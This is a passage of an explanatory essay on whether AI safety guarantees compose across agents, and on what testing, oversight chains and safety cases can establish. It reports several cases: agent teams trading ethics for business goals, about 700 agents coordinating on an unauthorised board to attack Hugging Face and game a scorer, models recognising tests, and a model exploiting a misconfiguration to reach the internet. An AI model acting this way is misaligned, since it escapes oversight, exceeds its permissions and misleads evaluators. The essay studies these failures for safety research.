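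Researchers may not have to start from scratch each time a system changes. Gross and colleagues could reuse each proof strategy on all 151 of their networks, because it was valid for any network of that design. But those networks had learned much the same method for finding the largest number. If retraining leads a language model to a different method, a reused calculation will still give a valid bound, but the bound may be too weak to be useful until somebody works out what the new network is doing.

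## Whether guarantees carry over from parts to wholes

Proving that each AI agent is safe on its own may not prove that several agents are safe together. Suppose two agents share a computer with 100 units of memory, and each has a correct proof that it never uses more than 60. Together they can still request 120 units and crash the computer. The guarantees would carry over to the pair if an engineer set each agent's limit based on the computer's total memory. With limits of 50 units each, the agents could never request more than 100 together.

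Fixed limits waste memory whenever one agent is idle. The engineer could instead write a small program that hands out memory and rejects any request that would take the total above 100. The proof then has to cover only that program, as with the payment system that enforces a spending limit.

### Promises that depend on other parties

Memory limits are an easy case because neither agent's limit depends on what the other does. But often an agent can meet its guarantee only if the agents around it meet theirs. Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning in the early 1980s to handle this problem when verifying programs that run at the same time. Each part has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. The engineer then proves that each part's assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees.

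Suppose agents A and B pass batches of jobs back and forth. Each has a proof that if it has never received more than 50 jobs at once, it won't send more than 50 at once.

1. A starts with at most 50 jobs, so its first batch contains at most 50.
2. B has therefore never received more than 50, so the batch it sends back contains at most 50.
3. The same now applies to A again, and so on forever.

This works even though each agent relies on the other, because each promise depends only on earlier batches, so neither agent can be the first to break its promise. If each agent instead promised to send at most 50 jobs provided that the other did so at the same moment, both could send 60 without breaking their promises.

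The method requires the engineer to know every party and every way the parties can affect one another. If a third agent with no proof starts sending jobs to A, A may receive 80 jobs at once, and A's guarantee no longer applies. A chip designer can list every wire between two circuits, but nobody can list all the ways a million people and their AI agents can affect one another.

### Großmann's argument that alignment does not compose

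Großmann argues that if a company justifies releasing a model by its alignment, the model has to stay aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If researchers need a separate standard for groups of agents, the guarantee hasn't carried over from the model to the group. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions, so somebody has to establish alignment again at each level.

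Even when a single model's answers are each safe, someone can combine them to obtain harmful information, as Glukhov and colleagues showed in work that Großmann cites. His example at the level of society is software that tells police where to patrol. If it sends more officers to an area, they record more crime there, and the software learns from those records to send even more. Ensign and colleagues found that this loop can run out of control even if the records accurately reflect the crime rate wherever officers go. Großmann also notes that public bodies rely on the effort it takes to submit a comment or an application to limit how many they receive. If AI agents remove most of this effort, they can overwhelm an office with submissions that are each acceptable.

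The two agents with limits of 60 are enough to show that safe parts don't always make a safe whole. But the agents with limits of 50 show that some guarantees do carry over. Großmann doesn't prove that alignment can never carry over. He also notes that none of the experiments he cites established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

His claim is much more convincing for open systems, where new parties keep arriving and nobody has specified how they affect one another. Assume-guarantee reasoning requires that information. In a closed system, having to prove safety again at each level is less of a setback than it sounds. The pair of agents with limits of 50 also needed a new proof, but it took one line because most of what it required had already been proved about the individual agents.

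### Which level the specification should describe

A proof about the whole needs a specification for the whole, and it isn't obvious whose goals that specification should express. Cells make up people, and people make up firms and societies. What is good at one level can be bad at another. A body stays healthy partly by killing its own damaged cells, and a firm may prosper by dismissing half its staff. Most people would write the specification in terms of individual human beings, which is a moral choice that we can't derive from a general rule about levels. Evolution shaped people, and people write programs, but we don't want AI to serve the spread of genes or the aims of a program.

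Verification engineers also care about the level for a practical reason. It is hard to prove that a system meets a specification with many separate requirements, because the requirements can interfere with one another. Ten requirements form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. A specification of human values would probably be very long.

Engineers can sometimes shorten a specification by verifying a larger system. A proof about a program normally relies on an exact description of the programming language. If the engineers also verify the compiler and the processor, this description becomes an intermediate step in the proof, and the final theorem describes only what the whole machine does. A mistake in the language description then either blocks the proof or does not affect the final theorem.

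Similarly, a theorem about a group of AI agents might not need to define alignment for each agent, or even mention human beings, although its proof could use a detailed model of them. But this helps only if the whole is easier to specify than its parts. That is often true of a computer but unlikely to be true of a society, because people's values conflict and change.

### Teams of agents with a business goal

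Experiments are needed to measure how often composition fails in practice. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and their main experiments used Claude Opus 4.1. They define alignment as following the principles that Anthropic publishes and trains Claude to follow.

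The researchers set 12 tasks in which ethical behaviour conflicts with a business goal. In ten of them, an AI consultancy writes a proposal for a client, such as a regional bank that wants more customers and higher profits. Each of these ten scenarios is based on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In the other two tasks, a team writes software. One program recommends news articles, and the researchers arranged the data so that false stories tend to attract more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

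On average, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this lead came from refusals, which received perfect ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without the refusals, the lead was still 2.27 points. An AI judge gave these scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

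Transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager agent divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider whether the overall plan was ethical. Agents that objected had little influence, because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation. A second agent approved it, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm.

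The ethical requirement applied to the whole task but was missing from the instructions for the separate jobs. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't compose "by default", and that developers have to design the organisation so that it preserves requirements that apply to the whole task. This claim is weaker than Großmann's because it leaves open the possibility that a good design would work. Finding one may be difficult, because adding reviews didn't close the gap.

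The gap also depends on the model. This table shows how far single agents led teams on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model almost closed the gap in two settings. In the news task, it improved single agents and teams equally, so the gap stayed the same. The researchers found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, although one of them scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. They also tested 90 team structures with 3 to 16 agents and found that the structure made little difference. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, even if the model almost closed the gap on other tasks.

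### Agents that follow the majority

Groups can also go wrong without a manager or a division of labour. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups, mostly of 50 agents, in which each agent supported one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support. The researchers tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opinions.

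Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h))),

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the agents follow the majority, and h measures their own bias towards A.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group supports B, then m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only about 8 per cent of the time. That is less than the 10 per cent who support A, so support for A falls. The group settles at about 94 per cent for B and stays there for a very long time, although every agent leans towards A. If h is 0.3 instead, the agent chooses A about 12 per cent of the time, so support for A grows and A eventually wins the majority.

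In general, a group can get stuck against its own bias if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula by starting groups with 95 per cent support for the opinion that the model didn't favour, and it correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs were at risk for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a small Gemini model and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

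An attacker could use this to change a group's opinion permanently. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents with the same fixed opinion to a group of 50. The group still held that opinion after the researchers removed the 35. For some pairs of opinions, an attacker would need to add a number of agents equal to less than 10 per cent of the group's size.

However, this experiment counts an agent as aligned if it follows the model's default opinion, and the pairs included cats and dogs. The agents couldn't discuss their reasons or remember their earlier choices. The experiment therefore measures conformity and doesn't show that groups become harmful.

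It also gives some hope for composition, because once the researchers had measured how agents respond to one another, they could predict what a whole group would do. Testing one agent alone can't measure β, since there is no majority to follow. A useful guarantee about an agent would similarly have to cover its responses to other agents. However, the formula is only a statistical fit for groups in which every agent sees all the others.

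### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents it was testing on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an internal service they shared. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A proof that assumed the agents were isolated would not have applied, because the shared service connected them.

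The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. They used signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another, but still sometimes came into conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and "recruiters" pressured agents that were low on budget to volunteer. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning: "We should obey collective".

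When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers".

The agents joined only partly because they were following the others. The short summary of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the reasons they gave. The most common was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, but this didn't stop the others.

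Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so this wasn't a case of aligned agents forming a misaligned group. But according to Wijk and colleagues, together they achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Evidence that one agent can't do much damage therefore doesn't establish a limit on the damage that 700 can do together.

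The details are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had too many transcripts to read and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying about the transcripts, but they aren't confident they would have.

### Chains of AI overseers

Some researchers hope to make AI safer by nesting oversight. A trusted AI would oversee a slightly more capable one, which would then oversee the next, until the chain reached systems that people couldn't oversee directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

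They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to defeat it. They give both players Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. If the stronger model's rating in the game is d points higher, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. But a game may favour one side, so a generally less capable overseer can still have the higher rating in that game. The researchers therefore measured how skill in each role rises with general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots.

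Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Dividing the gap into more steps makes each one easier but adds another chance to fail. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage at every level:

| Steps | Gap in ability at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
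|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here. If the game favours neither side, a single step succeeds about 9 per cent of the time and two steps about 6 per cent. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best in that case, provided that skill in both roles rises as fast as general ability.

They then applied the model to four games played by language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a hidden flaw in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game, the estimated success rates were:

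| Game | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the result for Debate is poor, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The rates are generally even lower for larger gaps.

The risks add up if developers repeat the process for each new generation, just as they would for an AI that repeatedly alters itself. If each complete chain has a 90 per cent chance of success and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control drops below half after seven generations.

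The figures come from simple games in which researchers told AIs to act as adversaries, so they are weak evidence about real attempts to escape control. The analysis also assumes that an AI that loses to its overseer at one step can be trusted as the overseer at the next. But catching a backdoor in one program doesn't make the AI that wrote it trustworthy. Developers would still have to correct that AI and confirm that the correction worked.

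Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. In the two-step example, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so multiplying gives 58 per cent for the chain. If the results can depend on each other in any way, the true figure could be anywhere from 52 to 76 per cent. The upper limit is 76 per cent because a chain cannot be more reliable than its least reliable step.

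A fixed proof checker doesn't need such a chain, but it can help only with properties that someone has specified and proved. An AI overseer can at least try to judge the rest.

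## What testing can establish without proof

Developers rely on tests for many kinds of bad behaviour because nobody has specified those behaviours precisely enough to prove anything about them. A test requires only a person or program that can recognise a bad answer. How much developers learn from passed tests depends on how many they ran and how closely those tests resembled real use.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

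Suppose a tester asks a chatbot n questions and gets no harmful answers. Assume that each answer has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others.

1. The chatbot passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. We want the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance, so we set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
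4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the tester would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent takes only a little over twice as many trials, but ruling out lower failure rates takes far more:

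| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in ten billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10 |

A chatbot that answers a billion questions a day and fails on one in a billion still fails about once a day. These failures hardly matter if each is a rude answer, but they matter a great deal if each helps somebody make a weapon.

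### What engineers did when they couldn't test enough

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

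Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In one program, it fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

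The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Developers who use several AI models to check one another's answers can't just multiply the error rates either.

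Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, they put the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing at

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run without failing therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To raise the chance of no failures in future use to 99 per cent, engineers would have to test the system without a failure for 99 times as long as people will use it. For a chatbot that will be used ten billion times, they would need 990 billion trials without a failure.

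Engineers can start with more confidence in a system if they trust the method that produced it. But if they knew nothing about the method beforehand, and it has produced n good systems in n attempts, the probability that the next system is good is only (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92 per cent after ten successes.

DO-178, the guidance for certifying airliner software, set out good practice in development and documentation but no failure probability, because its writers trusted no method of estimating one. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it couldn't fully verify the software. British nuclear guidelines didn't let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety systems.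 Engineers could test for the nuclear figure, because by the 3/n rule 30,000 trials without a failure are enough to support it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held after 20 years. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, but this left engineers with more doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever claiming a single numerical limit for all systems, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

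### Trials that resemble use

Developers can run a chatbot billions of times, so they have more trouble meeting the assumptions behind 3/n than reaching a large n.

The trials have to be independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, to test whether models seek extra power or resources. If a model passed all 180 trials and we treated them as independent, we could claim a failure rate below 1.7 per cent. But a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the other five, so Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit. With 30 questions, we can claim only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. Three billion prompts that a program generates from 1,000 templates have the same weakness.

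The trials also have to match the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. For language models, the conditions of use keep changing as people find new uses for them and developers connect them to new tools. A bound on the failure rate for ordinary questions doesn't cover attackers, who search for failures. As Agarwal argues, no finite set of queries can certify a model's behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs.

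The 3/n bound also depends on detecting every failure. If an AI judge misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the judge always misses one kind of failure, no number of trials can bound how often that kind occurs.

### Models that recognise tests

Many language models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked them which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

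This experiment measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about being tested unprompted. Other researchers look for signs of unprompted awareness in what models write while they work. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over an experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

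Models may be aware that they are being tested more often than their writing shows. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always put this awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of it in an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from their main set of behavioural tests.

There is less evidence that awareness of being tested changes what models do. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but most other results changed little. Anthropic cautions that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case this would also help it recognise misuse in real use. Kaplan cites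 a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

The bound on the failure rate weakens if a model behaves even slightly better when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of three million clean trials are evidence about real use, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound.

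### Arvan's argument

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that testing can't show that a model is aligned, however well researchers design the tests. He summarises a peer-reviewed paper of his in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can put a language model into an endless variety of situations, and researchers can test only a few of them.
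2. Endlessly many goals fit any finite record of behaviour. A model that has always told the truth may have learned "tell humans the truth", or it may have learned to tell the truth until it gains power on 1 January 2026 and then lie.
3. Both goals lead to the same behaviour until that date, so no test before it can tell them apart.
4. A model with a harmful goal would have a reason to hide it, so people would probably find out only after it had done harm.

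Arvan's date has now passed, but that rules out only one of the harmful goals, because we can replace 2026 with any later year.

The second step is correct, but the same doubt applies to gravity and to people. A dentist who has been honest for 20 years may have the goal of being honest only until next week. Her record can't rule this out, yet her patients reasonably ignore the possibility. The argument also counts against Arvan's own remedy, which is to control AI the way societies control people, through police, armed forces and social incentives. That remedy relies on inferring from a model's past behaviour that it will respond to incentives, but the same behaviour would fit a goal of responding to them only until 2030.

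So Arvan needs a reason why the inference is worse for AI than for dentists. One reason is that a model might recognise when it is being tested. Suppose that before testing there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is safe, a 49 per cent chance that it is careless and fails once in 1,000 trials on average, and a 1 per cent chance that it behaves well in every test but not afterwards. After 10,000 clean trials, the chance that it is careless falls to about 0.004 per cent. The chance that it behaves well only in tests rises to about 2 per cent, because such a model is as likely as a safe one to pass every trial. The same would be true of a dishonest dentist who always knew when someone was checking, but patients have other grounds for trusting dentists.

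Some of those grounds come from biology and shared experience. The dentist has the same kind of brain as her patients and grew up among other people, and we know a lot about how people like her behave. A language model learned similar behaviour by another route, so its good answers in one setting are weaker evidence of how it will behave in another. Kaplan describes an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training in a chat format made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

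AI systems can also move into a new setting much faster than people can. A dentist gains responsibility over years, while a company can give a model access to a million customers' accounts overnight. Arvan observes that no safety test has covered a model with real power over humanity. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing a trusted design as little as possible at each step. Developers could likewise extend a model's powers gradually, establishing a safety record at each level before going further, though this wouldn't expose a model that would misbehave only at the last level.

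In other respects, AI is easier to study than people. Researchers can run exact copies of a model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, and they can look inside it. Arvan thinks looking inside doesn't help, because a model may always learn a misaligned concept later. That is a fair worry about a system that keeps learning, but if a model's weights stay fixed, any difference between "always tell the truth" and "tell the truth until 2030" is already in them, however hard it is to find.

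### Evidence from inside the model

Kaplan's experiment shows how internal evidence can reveal a change that behavioural tests miss. He used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Unlike Llama, Qwen can reason step by step before it answers. He retrained copies of each model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He then asked the copies questions about topics such as self-interest and harmful requests, and measured how far their internal activity had moved in directions that other researchers had linked to particular traits.

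In Llama, the answers and the internal readings shifted together as the share of harmful advice grew. Qwen's internal readings also shifted steadily, but its answers changed noticeably only when 90 per cent of the training advice was harmful. At 75 per cent, two AI scoring methods couldn't distinguish its answers from those of a copy trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off the reasoning in the same retrained copies, their answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose, in line with the internal readings.

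A company that tested this model with reasoning on could therefore have approved it and then run it with reasoning off to save money. Kaplan found no sign that the model used its reasoning to hide bad intentions, since the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers.

The result comes from a preprint about two small models that Kaplan deliberately changed. A behavioural test with reasoning off would also have caught the problem, but the internal readings give a reason to run one. These readings cover only the traits that researchers know how to look for, and outside testers usually can't take them on a closed model. They can reveal that a model has changed, but not how often it will do harm.

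### The sizes of risk that testing can bound

Testing works well for common failures that a judge can recognise, in conditions that testers can reproduce. With a few million suitable trials, developers can show that such failures happen less than once in a million uses. They can test for many everyday faults this way, such as giving a wrong dose for a common medicine.

Testing can bound the failure rate at one in a billion for short tasks. If each answer takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies of a model can complete three billion trials in about five weeks. The testers would still need enough independent, realistic questions and a judge that almost never misses a failure. If each task takes ten hours, the same 10,000 copies would need about 340 years. Methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs can reduce the number of trials, but so far only for outputs that are easy to define.

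After release, ordinary use provides more evidence. Ten billion harmless uses would bound the failure rate at about three in ten billion, provided that people notice failures and neither the model nor its use changes. But people can get this evidence only by taking the risk. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

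Tests before release can't establish a useful upper bound on the risk of a disaster that would happen only under conditions nobody can safely create, such as a model having real control of a country's power grid. Testers can simulate those conditions, but the 3/n rule gives a bound only for the simulation. To apply that bound to the real grid, they have to assume the model would behave the same way there.

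## What safety cases, auditors and law can supply

Flying became safe without a proof that airliners never crash. Investigators worked out why aircraft had crashed, engineers changed the designs, and regulators made airlines follow new rules. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak puts the rate at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. People who would rely on institutions for AI safety point out that nobody made aviation, medicine or banking safe with a single theorem. They think alignment has to be maintained, just as an airline has to keep servicing an aircraft after its first safe flight. Even a system proven to be aligned would need monitoring, because the proof's assumptions could stop being true.

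Barak uses aviation mainly to show how long such care takes to work. Deaths per passenger-kilometre fell by a factor of about 100 over 50 years, halving roughly every seven and a half years. He gives two reasons why AI will be harder. Developers don't have 50 years, because AI may go from the equivalent of a bicycle to a spaceship in a decade. They also can't track a single outcome such as a safe landing, because general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Even at the airliners' failure rate, a chatbot answering a billion questions a day would fail about 60 times a day.

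Barak also thinks that detecting misuse matters more than preventing it, and a simple calculation supports this. If a filter lets through one dangerous request in ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A monitor that flags only one dangerous request in ten has the same 88 per cent chance of detecting the attacker at least once over those 20 attempts. Repeated attempts therefore favour detection over prevention, provided that somebody responds in time and a single answer doesn't do irreversible harm.

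### What a safety case contains

Engineers in several dangerous industries have to write down why they believe a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of those. It should also list the conditions under which the argument no longer holds.

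*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case requires the developer to show that the risk is acceptable, instead of leaving critics to show that the model is dangerous, so a gap in the evidence counts against the developer.

A proof can supply part of the evidence in a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced models, expects safety cases to combine mathematical arguments with experiments and facts about the company and its users. AISI also counts negative evidence, such as a well-motivated "red team" trying and failing to break the safeguards.

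### A safety case for one training run

Suppose a company wants to train a coding agent for 30 days. It claims that *during this run, the agent will not alter any computer outside the research cluster*. It argues that the agent can't reach other computers, and that if it does, staff will stop it before it alters anything.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What kind of support it can have |
|---|---|---|
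| The firewall program forwards messages only to approved addresses | A machine-checked proof about the program | Proven |
| The firewall in use runs that program with the right settings | Inspection and attempts to connect | Tested |
| No other route leads out of the cluster | A red team looks for one and fails | Tested |
| Monitors notice an escape early enough for staff to stop it | Staged escapes | Tested |
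| The red team was as capable as the agent and tried as hard | Experts compare their abilities | Judged |
| The remaining risk is worth taking | Managers or a public authority decide | Judged |

Only the step about the firewall program could be fully proved today. If the monitors catch all of 300 independent staged escapes, the 3/n rule puts their miss rate below 1 per cent. If experts also judge the chance of an escape during the run to be 2 per cent, multiplying the two gives a one in 5,000 risk of an undetected escape.

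That figure assumes that real escapes resemble the staged ones. An agent might get out by taking over a machine that the monitors also depend on. The monitors could then miss every real escape, in which case the risk would be 2 per cent, a hundred times higher. A good safety case needs an argument that the safeguards won't fail together, and that argument will often rest on judgement.

The company should also list what would void the case. The case would no longer hold if someone connected a new service to the cluster, changed the firewall's settings, or let the run continue past 30 days. It would also fail if training made the agent more capable than the red team, or if researchers found that the agent behaved differently when it recognised a test.

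Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that an internal research model at OpenAI exploited a misconfiguration in September 2026 to gain limited internet access. A theorem about a correctly configured network could have been true throughout the incident, so the table needs a separate line for the settings.

### Arguments for more capable models

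The institute has published several partial safety cases, which it calls sketches or templates. AISI's *Safety Cases* lists four from December 2024 to June 2025. They cover a model's inability to carry out cyberattacks, control of a model that may be untrustworthy, alignment through debate, and safeguards against misuse.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer can argue that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the model could help an attacker, chooses tasks that stand in for them, and shows that the model can't do those tasks. This is the easiest kind of safety case to make because it doesn't require knowing the model's goals, but it fails once the model can do the tasks. OpenAI couldn't have made this argument for its Astra model in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that the model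 might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the higher of the two levels in the company's safety framework.

It can argue instead that its controls would stop the model even if the model tried to do harm, as in the table above. Or it can argue that the model wouldn't try. The debate sketch takes this second route, and needs four claims to hold:

1. Training has made the model good at a game in which two AIs debate in front of a judge.
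2. A model that is good at this game is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while people use it.
4. People use it where a few mistakes do no great harm.

Researchers can test the first claim. The second depends partly on mathematical results about debate and partly on whether people judge debates as those results assume. The third requires a guarantee to keep holding while the system changes. The fourth limits where the company may use the model, so even this argument for alignment relies on something outside the model.

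AISI says nobody can yet build full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, particularly for the risk of losing control of them. The open problems listed in its account of its safety case work include how to state the main claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, and how far test results generalise. The main claim is a specification, so safety cases share the difficulty that proofs have in stating one. But a reviewer can accept a claim in ordinary English and argue about borderline cases, which a proof checker can't do.

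### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most of this work covered models that a company is about to use or release. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, before release, so a safety case written for the launch would have come too late. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

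The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard. Alignment measures include checking training tasks for ways to cheat and penalising models that exploit them. Containment includes using partly trained models to attack OpenAI's own isolated environments and find weak points. Monitoring includes tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live alert system. OpenAI also advises developers not to let automatic graders see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

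Several senior managers would review the safety case for each run, and any one of them could veto it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. That rule is exact enough to verify, although the judgement about which events deserve an alert is too inexact to verify in the same way.

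OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks the full list would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

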